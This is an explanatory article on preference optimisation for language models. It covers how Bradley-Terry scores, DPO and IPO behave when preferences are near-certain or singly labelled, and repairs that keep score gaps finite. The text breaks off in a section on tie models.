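# Overfitting when preferences are nearly certain: Bradley-Terry rewards and identity preference optimisation (IPO)

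## How comparisons become scores, and scores become a trained model

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between outputs instead of on correct answers. A person, or sometimes another model, marks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. An algorithm then uses thousands of these judgements to adjust the model so that it is more likely to produce the kind of output that was preferred. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot easily write down a rule for it. Developers of language models typically apply it after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers.

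The usual methods turn the comparisons into numerical scores with Bradley-Terry, a statistical model from 1952. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced one kind of overfitting to that step and proposed another objective, identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO keeps most of what those methods use, including the data, the starting model and the penalty for moving away from that model.

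### Preference pairs

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought learning a reward from human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error on a numerical reward) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents that had no access to the task's own reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

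Each record in a language-model preference dataset is a *preference pair*: a prompt x, a winning output y_w and a losing output y_l. The *policy*, π, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The *sampling distribution*, μ, is the distribution from which the two outputs shown to the judge were drawn.

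In the textbook case, μ and π_ref are the same model, but with public datasets they often differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used a dialogue dataset whose answers came from an unidentified large language model. They fine-tuned another model on the winning answers and used it as the reference policy, to bring π_ref closer to the data.

Judges may disagree about which of two summaries of a forum post is better because one wants a short summary and another wants the detail. Azar and colleagues therefore define the *preference probability* p(y ≻ y′) as the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y′. If four judges in five prefer y, then p = 0.8. The same number can also describe one judge whose answer varies between occasions, because of tiredness or because the pair is close. If we ignore ties, the chance that y′ wins is 1 − p.

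A dataset usually contains one judgement per pair rather than p itself. Each judgement is like a single toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Rafailov and colleagues' study of forum-post summaries gives some idea of how certain real preferences are. People agreed with each other 65% of the time when the two systems were of similar quality, and 87% of the time when one was clearly worse. If every pair in a group had the same p and judges answered independently, two judges would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². On those rough assumptions, 65% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.77 for the favoured summary, and 87% to about 0.93.

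### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in *Biometrika* in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already described the idea in 1929 for ranking chess players. In a later review of the field, Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications. The model gives each item one score, r, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one item beats the other:

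p(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For language models the score also depends on the prompt x, but we can omit x from the notation because comparisons only involve outputs for the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

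The inverse of the logistic function, the *logit*, converts a win probability p back into a score gap, log(p/(1 − p)), with natural logarithms throughout. An output that wins 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1, and log 4 = 1.39, so its score is 1.39 above its rival's. At p = 0.99 the odds are 99 to 1 and the gap is 4.60. The gap is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

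Because the model uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own. The comparisons must also be consistent with each other. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, the score gaps add up to 2.77, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the model must predict that A beats C with probability 0.94. Real judgements may not match this prediction, and no Bradley-Terry scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model is popular partly because it is simple. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) gives several justifications for it, including a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of pairwise comparison by an explicit measure of simplicity.

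To estimate the scores, developers usually train a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. Training minimises the logistic loss, averaged over the recorded pairs:

loss(r) = −average of log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

A pair contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the loss when the winner and loser have equal scores, and 0.22 when the winner's score is 1.39 higher.

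Suppose 100 judges see the same pair and 80 choose y. As the gap grows, the loss falls on those 80 records and rises on the other 20, so the average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.8, at a gap of 1.39. With enough judgements per pair, minimising the loss therefore recovers p. Azar and colleagues state more generally that if true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows.

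### From scores to a policy

The next step is to change the policy so that its outputs score well. Maximising the score alone is risky, because the reward model has only seen outputs of the kind in its training data, and its scores elsewhere are guesses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, therefore added a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the original language model. The resulting objective is:

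J(π) = average of r(y) over outputs from π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over outputs from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient τ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Azar and colleagues use this symbol, while Rafailov and colleagues write β for the same quantity.

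This objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all possible outputs, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing J by τ, writing r(y)/τ as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/τ), and gathering the terms under one logarithm gives J(π)/τ = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_best). The policy does not affect log Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_best, so π_best is the only policy that maximises J.

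In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows with its score. The parameter τ controls how steeply the factor grows. Take a toy case with two outputs, each with probability 0.5 under π_ref, and a score gap of 1.39, which corresponds to p = 0.8:

| τ | Odds of the favoured output under the best policy | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
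| 10 | 1.15 to 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | about 1,050,000 to 1 | 0.999999 |

A large τ keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, while a small τ puts nearly all the probability on the output with the higher score. If τ = 1 and the reference policy gives both outputs equal probability, the trained model produces the favoured output exactly as often as judges prefer it.

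The bottom row, which uses the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues (0.1), may be less alarming than it looks. A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, so a long answer may start with a probability so small that the answer is still rare after a millionfold increase.

The exact solution is of little direct use because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this method needs four models in memory at once and is difficult to tune.

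### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids both the separate reward model and the trial and error. The trick is to read the exact solution backwards. If π is the best policy for some set of scores, then those scores must have been:

r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. A policy and a reference policy together define it, with no further network. Log Z is still out of reach, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. It cancels:

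r(y_w) − r(y_l) = τ · h, where h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

The *log-ratio gap* h measures how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference policy does. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so h = 0 for every pair. If the policy then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, h = log 4 = 1.39.

Putting τh in place of the score gap in the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

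loss(π) = −average of log σ(τh)

This is an ordinary classification loss, and training needs only the two models π and π_ref. Each step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of τσ(−τh). The weight is τ/2 at the start, larger for pairs the implicit reward ranks wrongly, and smaller for pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

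The loss has no separate KL term, so the penalty enters only through π_ref, which is part of h, and τ, which multiplies h. For a pair with p = 0.8 and many judgements, the loss is lowest at τh = 1.39, so the target is h = 1.39 when τ = 1 and h = 13.9 when τ = 0.1. Exponentiating these targets gives the odds in the table (exp(13.9) is roughly a million), as expected if DPO and the KL-penalised objective have the same solution. A value of 13.9 is less extreme than it looks because h sums contributions from every token (a word or piece of a word) in both answers. Over two answers of 200 tokens each, it averages about 0.035 per token.

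Rafailov and colleagues proved that the shortcut does not restrict which rewards a policy can express, provided π_ref gives every output some probability. Among all the sets of scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. Azar and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum point.

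In practice the two methods can still differ, because neither reaches its optimum exactly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so about 57% of the time. DPO spread largely because it achieved results like this while being much simpler to run.

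### Two meanings of overfitting

The word "overfitting" has two meanings in this literature, and they call for different measurements.

Azar and colleagues use "overfitting" for a policy that fits the recorded preferences at the expense of the KL penalty. When this happens, raising τ to strengthen the penalty for departing from π_ref no longer changes the trained policy. A developer can check for it by training at several values of τ and comparing each result with π_ref, which requires no new data. The problem can in principle arise even when the developer knows every p exactly.

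*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes overfitting in the more familiar sense, where training accuracy improves while test accuracy gets worse. Detecting it requires examples that the model has not seen. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, held out about 37% of the comparisons from each of their reward predictors and tracked how much higher the loss was on those than on the training set.

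Neither problem implies the other. A policy may put all its probability on one answer, so that the KL penalty has no effect, and still do very well on new prompts if that kind of answer really is better. It may also stay close to π_ref and do badly on new prompts, because the little it learned was noise in the labels. Xiao and colleagues write that DPO overfits its preference pairs and performs poorly on prompts unlike those in training. The second half of that claim is about new data, and showing that τ no longer constrains the policy would not establish it. In the argument for IPO, "overfitting" on its own means that the KL penalty has lost its effect.

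## Why near-certain preferences make the scores run to infinity

The logit has no upper limit, so the KL penalty stops working when one output always wins. Azar and colleagues showed why by writing a more general objective in which the logit is one of many possible functions.

### The ΨPO objective

They call it Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. It has preference probabilities where the RLHF objective has scores:

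average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over outputs y from the policy π and opponents y′ from the sampling distribution μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of p, and its shape determines how much an output gains when its chance of winning goes up.

Proposition 1 in their paper connects ΨPO to the standard methods. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ is the logit, then ΨPO, RLHF and DPO all have the same best policy. The proof is short. Under Bradley-Terry, the logit of p is the score gap:

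logit p(y ≻ y′) = r(y) − r(y′)

Averaging over opponents gives r(y) minus the average score of an output from μ. That average does not depend on y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the average of r(y) minus the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues had already proved that DPO matches RLHF, so DPO has the same best policy.

The exact solution from the previous section carries over, with an average of Ψ in place of the score:

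π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z, where g(y) = average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ from μ

If g(y) is finite for every output, a large enough τ shrinks g(y)/τ towards zero and brings the policy back to π_ref. But an infinite g(y) stays infinite however large τ is. When Ψ is the logit, an output with one certain win and no certain losses has an infinite g(y), even if μ produces the beaten opponent only once in a thousand draws. A bounded Ψ, such as the one IPO uses, keeps g(y) finite.

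Proposition 1 depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. When judgements form a cycle, for example, ΨPO with the logit can have a different best policy from RLHF and DPO. This can't happen with only two outputs, because a single score gap can reproduce any p strictly between 0 and 1.

### How steep the logit is

| Change in p | Increase in p | Increase in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
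| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the logit more than five times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, although p changes by less than a tenth as much. Each further nine adds about 2.30 (log 10), so the logit grows without limit as p approaches 1. Its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.999.

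Azar and colleagues note that the objective therefore rewards a small gain near certainty as much as a large gain near an even split, and they suggest that this may be undesirable. Improving from 998 wins in 1,000 to 999 counts about as much as improving from 500 to 667, because the odds of winning roughly double in both cases. This scale can make sense when losing means giving a dangerous answer, since halving the losses from two in 1,000 to one may then matter a great deal, but it is a strange scale for judging which of two summaries people like.

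### Two outputs and one preference

Take two outputs, y₁ and y₂, with π_ref and μ both giving each a probability of 0.5, and let p be the probability that y₁ wins. Half of y₁'s opponents are copies of itself, where the logit is zero, and half are y₂. So g(y₁) is half of logit(p), g(y₂) is minus half of logit(p), and the difference between them is logit(p). The best policy's odds in favour of y₁ are exp(logit(p)/τ). This gives the following probabilities for y₁:

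| p | logit(p) | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic, and the τ = 10 column shows that this happens gradually for any p below 1. For the winner's probability to reach 0.99 at τ = 10, p would have to be within about 10⁻²⁰ of 1. A developer who knew that p was 0.999999 and found the winner's probability of 0.80 too high could lower it to 0.53 by raising τ to 100.

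Unlike the other rows, the bottom row does not change with τ. Strictly speaking, it has no best policy, only a limit that policies can approach. For a pair in which the same response is always preferred, the DPO loss is 0.0067 at τh = 5 and 0.000045 at τh = 10, and it keeps falling however large the log-ratio gap h becomes.

So the complete failure needs a p of exactly 1. Few real preferences can be that certain, but recorded ones often are.

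### A few labels can look like certainty

DPO is trained only on the labels, so its loss uses the share of labels that favour y₁ in place of the true preference p. With one label per pair, that share is always 0 or 1, whatever the value of p.

More labels help only slowly. If judges answer independently, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) assumes in its analysis of the DPO loss. Azar and colleagues use a true preference of 0.8 as their example. The chance that all n labels favour the better output is then 0.8ⁿ:

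| Labels per pair | True p = 0.8 | True p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

With one label per pair, every pair looks certain. If one response is preferred with probability p = 0.8 or 0.95, the label points the wrong way for 20% or 5% of pairs. With five labels per pair and p = 0.8, about a third of pairs are still unanimous, and the fitted score gap for each of them is infinite, when it should be 1.39.

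Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved this for whole datasets in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no output appears in more than one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for every output. Training can then widen the gap on one pair without changing any other. Each pair's loss approaches zero only as its gap goes to infinity, so the total loss approaches its lowest value only as every gap goes to infinity. This holds for every positive τ.

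The assumption of separate parameters is strong. A real network uses the same weights for all its outputs, so widening one gap may narrow another. Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. A large model could therefore plausibly fit every label, but this does not show that it does so in actual training.

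They also point out that τ can slow the approach to the limit without changing the limit. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, exp(τh) eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to τh. A run that stops early will therefore have a finite h, and late in training a larger τ still means a smaller h. The result of such a run depends on both τ and when the developer stops.

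*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly argues that the logistic loss treats the target probability of every recorded pair as 1, which only an infinite score gap can reach. This applies to both DPO and separate reward models, but in practice regularisation and incomplete fitting often keep a separate reward model's scores finite.

### When comparisons overlap

A unanimous pair does not always produce infinite scores if outputs appear in several comparisons. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist if and only if the outputs cannot be split into two groups with one group winning every comparison between them (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*).

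Suppose A beat B in three comparisons out of four, and C lost its only comparison, which was against B. If A and B form one group and C forms another, the first group won every comparison between the groups. C's score therefore runs to minus infinity relative to both A and B, while the gap between A and B stays at log 3, or 1.10. Butler and Whelan's rules also give A a fitted probability of 1 against C, although nobody compared the two. A single win for C over either A or B would make all the scores finite.

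Put another way, Ford's condition requires a chain of wins from every item to every other. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) traces the divergence to the assumption in maximum-likelihood fitting that all scores, however large, are equally plausible before any data arrive. Under that assumption, only a recorded loss counts against a very large score.

Most sports leagues meet the condition, unlike most language-model datasets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares the two situations. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N outputs, because each output appears once. Estimating N separate scores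 takes on the order of N log N random comparisons.

### How datasets come to look certain

Preferences most often look certain because each pair has only one label, usually to save money. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from judges who each give a fixed answer and differ only in their personal biases, so one person's answer is not enough to determine p.

Some datasets collect several opinions on each comparison but keep only a binary label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes soft labels, which estimate p from a vote among raters or from an AI system's scores, and notes that applying a threshold turns them back into binary labels. A three-to-two vote and a five-to-nil vote for the same response then get the same label.

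For example, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) built preference data from a survey of global opinion that gives the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer to a question. They took a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. If 40% of people chose answer A and 35% chose B, then 53% of the people who chose either one chose A, but in the preference data A beats B every time.

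Labels computed from a metric are certain because a fixed rule always labels the same pair the same way. For example, a correct answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution is always preferred to an incorrect one, and in some translation data a professional's correction is always ranked above the machine's draft. Labels from a reward model or a deterministic AI judge are just as certain, even when they are wrong.

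Best-of-N sampling can make labels certain too. A model produces N candidate answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs that answer with one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed two common versions, in which the rejected answer is either a random other candidate or the worst one. They assume that every answer has a hidden true score and that the judge never makes a mistake, so the same answer wins whenever the same two are paired. Bradley-Terry training on such data widens the score gap in every pair, and the loss has no minimum at finite scores unless something bounds them.

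Pukdee and colleagues also studied a version with finite scores, in which the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. The same two answers can then appear in either order, because a middling answer may be the best of a weak batch and a strong one may turn up as the rejected draw. An answer's ideal score is the logarithm of its probability of being the best of N divided by its ordinary probability, plus a constant. Applying their formula to ten equally likely answers, and comparing the best answer with the one ranked fifth from the bottom, gives:

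| N | Score gap | Implied probability that the best answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 5.17 | 0.994 |
| 16 | 10.91 | 0.99998 |

Every row compares the same two answers, and only the method of building the dataset differs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such gaps grow in proportion to N, plus a bounded remainder. The theory assumes error-free judges, but human judges make mistakes, so real Best-of-N data will be less extreme than it implies.

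Wide gaps also have a benefit. In an experiment with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled by an existing reward model, Pukdee and colleagues found that 2,048 pairs with N = 16 trained a new reward model to the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They measured how often the new model ranked a test pair correctly, which depends only on the sign of the gap, whereas the distance a policy moves from π_ref depends on the gap's size. A dataset can therefore be excellent for learning which answer is better but misleading about how far to move towards it.

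### When the collapse is an error

If everyone prefers one output and the labels are right, always producing it may be the correct policy, as with an arithmetic question that has one correct and one incorrect answer. At τ = 10 and p = 0.99, the penalty makes the best policy in the two-output case give the incorrect answer 39% of the time, so a developer would welcome losing the penalty here.

But judges can be unanimous even when their preference is weak. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the score gap measures a difference in quality relative to the spread of the judges' biases. If every judge notices a missing comma and none of them minds it much, p is still 1 and the gap is infinite. In the RLHF objective, that infinite gain outweighs the finite penalty for moving away from π_ref.

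With scarce data, the certainty itself may be false. Suppose many prompts each have two possible answers, a true p of 0.8 and one label. A policy that has collapsed onto the recorded winners always gives the better answer on about 80% of prompts and always gives the worse one on the rest. The best policy for the true preferences at τ = 1 gives the better answer 80% of the time on every prompt, so the two policies give it equally often on average. But with the collapsed policy, the developer can't hedge by raising τ, because this no longer moves the policy towards π_ref on the prompts where the label was wrong.

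Noisy labels cause similar damage even when everyone actually agrees. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* considers labels that flip with some fixed probability. If 5% of labels flip and each pair has very many labels, the observed preference approaches 0.95 and the score gap approaches 2.94, so the noise keeps the gap finite. But if each pair has only one label, about one pair in twenty is labelled the wrong way round, and training pushes the probability of the better output in those pairs towards zero, just as it does for the worse output in the other pairs.

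The problem most often affects rarely sampled outputs. If an output appears in only one comparison and loses, DPO drives its probability towards zero. When every output appears exactly once, this happens to half of them. Even an output with an even chance of winning each comparison has a one in eight chance of losing all three if it appears in three. Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive than a single output receiving all the probability, but much more common in real data. They argue that when there is so little evidence about an output, the policy should stay close to π_ref for safety.

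DPO can also go wrong when the labels are correct. Fisch and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the DPO loss falls to its lower limit whenever the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners' stay above zero, however small the winners' probabilities are. A policy that starts with probability 0.3 on the winner, 0.3 on the loser and 0.4 on outputs that no judge has seen could end with 0.01 on the winner, 0 on the loser and 0.99 on the unseen outputs. Its loss would be as low as if it always gave the winner, even though the judges' unanimous preference for the winner is no reason to favour outputs they never saw.

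Where people really do disagree, whether an infinite score gap is a problem depends on what the developer wants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, uses the term "preference collapse" for a policy that always gives the highest-scoring output and ignores minority preferences. Maximising the score without a KL penalty produces such a policy, and an infinite score gap has the same result even with the penalty. A developer who wants the most popular answer every time may accept this. Ramesh and colleagues wanted a model that matched the spread of opinion in each country, so always giving the top answer would be a mistake. They trained on their survey pairs with IPO, so their study illustrates how such labels arise but does not test whether DPO would have collapsed on them.

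## Why a separate reward model often overfits less, and repairs that keep Bradley-Terry

RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss that DPO uses, so unanimous labels should also push its scores towards infinity. But Azar and colleagues suspect that standard RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward models underfit. The scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect when the policy is trained.

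DPO skips the reward model and so, on this account, loses the protection that underfitting it provides. Azar and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test it, because their experiments compare DPO with IPO and include no separate reward model. They cite Christiano and colleagues for the claim that regularising the rewards matters in RLHF. Developers cannot rely on underfitting, since a reward model can also overfit, as a two-dimensional example in a later section shows.

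### When the two methods must agree

The earlier result that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, Proposition 4 in Azar and colleagues' paper, assumes that some finite reward function r minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, so it need not contradict this explanation.

The proof compares the two losses. Each reward function r has a best policy π_r, and the DPO loss of π_r equals the Bradley-Terry loss of r because τh under π_r equals the score gap under r. Every policy is also the best policy for some reward function, called its implicit reward. If r minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, then π_r minimises the DPO loss, because any policy with a lower DPO loss would have an implicit reward with a lower Bradley-Terry loss than r.

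If a pair's labels are unanimous and neither output appears in another pair, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair has no finite minimiser. Both methods then keep widening the reward gap between the two outputs, so the final policy depends on how far each training run gets.

### Stopping early

For a single unanimous pair, we can calculate how far training gets. Let the score gap Δ start at zero and follow the gradient of the loss −log σ(Δ) continuously, as gradient descent does when its steps are very small. The gap then grows at the rate σ(−Δ), or 1/(1 + exp(Δ)), and integrating from zero gives:

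Δ + exp(Δ) − 1 = t

Here t is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The last two columns show the winner's probability under the best policy for that gap, again with equal reference probabilities:

| t | Score gap Δ | Winner's probability, τ = 1 | Winner's probability, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.72 |
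| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.80 |

The gap grows logarithmically, as it did for DPO, so training for 10,000 units instead of 100 only doubles it. Early stopping therefore works without precise timing.

The same calculation applies to DPO, except that its gradient acts on h with weight τσ(−τh), which gives τh + exp(τh) − 1 = τ²t. At t = 10,000 and τ = 10, DPO gives the winner a probability of 0.80, against 0.72 for the reward model in the table. At τ = 0.1, DPO is less extreme, reaching h = 46, while the best policy for the reward model's gap has h = 92. Training times are not strictly comparable, because a step changes a policy and a reward model in different ways, but the calculation suggests that stopping early protects DPO too. If reward models do give more protection, it probably comes from how people train them, for example with explicit regularisation or fewer passes over the data.

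Some evidence from a real model supports this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model with DPO. They generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and paired the best with the worst, so every label was certain. On similar pairs held out from training, the average of τh was 8.2 at τ = 0.1, 9.5 at τ = 0.5 and 10.0 at τ = 1. Dividing by τ gives average log-ratio gaps of 82, 19 and 10. The standard deviations across pairs were larger than the averages, but raising τ clearly still restrained the policy, so the complete failure in which τ has no effect did not occur in these runs.

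Choosing when to stop is harder. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with DPO and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to those of the starting model. This win rate rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped. The usual rule of stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest did not select the best checkpoint, and a higher held-out loss often went with a better win rate. Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an option because developers cannot monitor the quality of generated answers during training. That seems too strong, since they measured it themselves across epochs, although doing so takes much more computation than calculating a loss.

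### Capping the score gap

Another approach is to change the loss so that its minimum is finite. The simplest way is to penalise large scores:

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) + c · (r(y_w)² + r(y_l)²)

For a single pair, the penalty for a gap of Δ is smallest when the winner scores Δ/2 and the loser −Δ/2. The penalty is then cΔ²/2, and the loss is lowest where σ(−Δ) = cΔ. This gives a gap of 3.4 for c = 0.01 and 5.2 for c = 0.001, so even a weak penalty keeps the gap finite. The penalty has little effect on pairs whose preference probability is already well measured. With p = 0.8, many labels and c = 0.01 per label, the gap shrinks only from 1.39 to 1.31.

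If the developer applies the penalty once per output rather than once per label, ten unanimous labels outweigh it more than one label does. For c = 0.01, the gap rises from 3.4 with one label to 5.2 with ten. This is sensible, because ten judges who agree are better evidence of a strong preference than one.

*Label smoothing* changes the target instead. The developer picks a small number ε and treats each recorded winner as if it had won with probability 1 − ε:

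loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

The minimum is at σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so the gap cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. In DPO the cap applies to τh, so for ε = 0.01 the log-ratio gap stops at 4.6/τ, and a larger τ again makes it smaller. With ε = 0.01, smoothing in effect turns a preference probability of 1 into 0.99, at which the KL penalty is still effective.

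Smoothing caps the reward gap at the same value for one label as for a thousand unanimous ones, unlike a penalty on each output. The developer also has to guess ε. If the true preference is 0.8 and there is one label, ε = 0.01 still produces a gap of 4.6, when the correct gap is 1.39. Setting ε = 0.2 would fix this pair but make the gap too small for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, reach a similar cap by a different route. Their reward model outputs a probability distribution over the win probability z instead of a single estimate. The distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean m and concentration k. The mean is σ of the score gap, as in Bradley-Terry, and a larger k means more confidence. The loss for a recorded win is:

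loss = −average of log z + w · KL(Beta(mk, (1 − m)k) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every win probability as equally plausible. This KL term compares beliefs about one pair, so it is separate from the penalty that keeps a policy near π_ref. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any w above zero, the loss has exactly one minimum:

m = (1 + 1/w) / (2 + 1/w), and k = 2 + 1/w

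Both values are finite and m is below 1, so the theorem rules out solutions at the boundary. The score gap is log(1 + 1/w), or 2.4 for w = 0.1. The formula for m is the same as the estimate from 1/w observed wins plus one imaginary win for each side. For a single pair with w = 0.1, label smoothing with ε = 0.083 gives the same gap. The theorem treats m and k as free numbers for each pair, but a real network has to produce them for all pairs with shared weights.

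Hong and colleagues designed the model so that users could steer it with example comparisons in its prompt. They divide w by the number of examples, so with w = 0.1 and 16 examples, the ideal gap rises to 5.1. To test the KL term, they reversed a fraction of the example preferences and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.10 with the KL term and 0.25 without it. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same kind of examples had a mismatch of 0.26, so the improvement came from the KL term and the Beta distribution alone added little.

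The gains in accuracy over an ordinary reward model were smaller. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models rank better answers above worse ones, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples. Hong and colleagues also used their model as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With a base KL weight of 0.1, the trained model solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% for a program that checked answers exactly. With a weight of 0.5, the result fell to 50.2%. The reward in these runs was the score multiplied by a measure of confidence, a heuristic that the theorem does not cover.

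### Letting judges declare a tie

Bradley-Terry has no place for a judge who sees no difference between two outputs. Developers usually discard such pairs, which makes the remaining preferences look more certain than they were. Chen and colleagues put two older models with ties into DPO. The first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α:

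P(y_w wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) · σ(Δ − α) · σ(−Δ − α)

Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. A parameter ν controls how common ties are:

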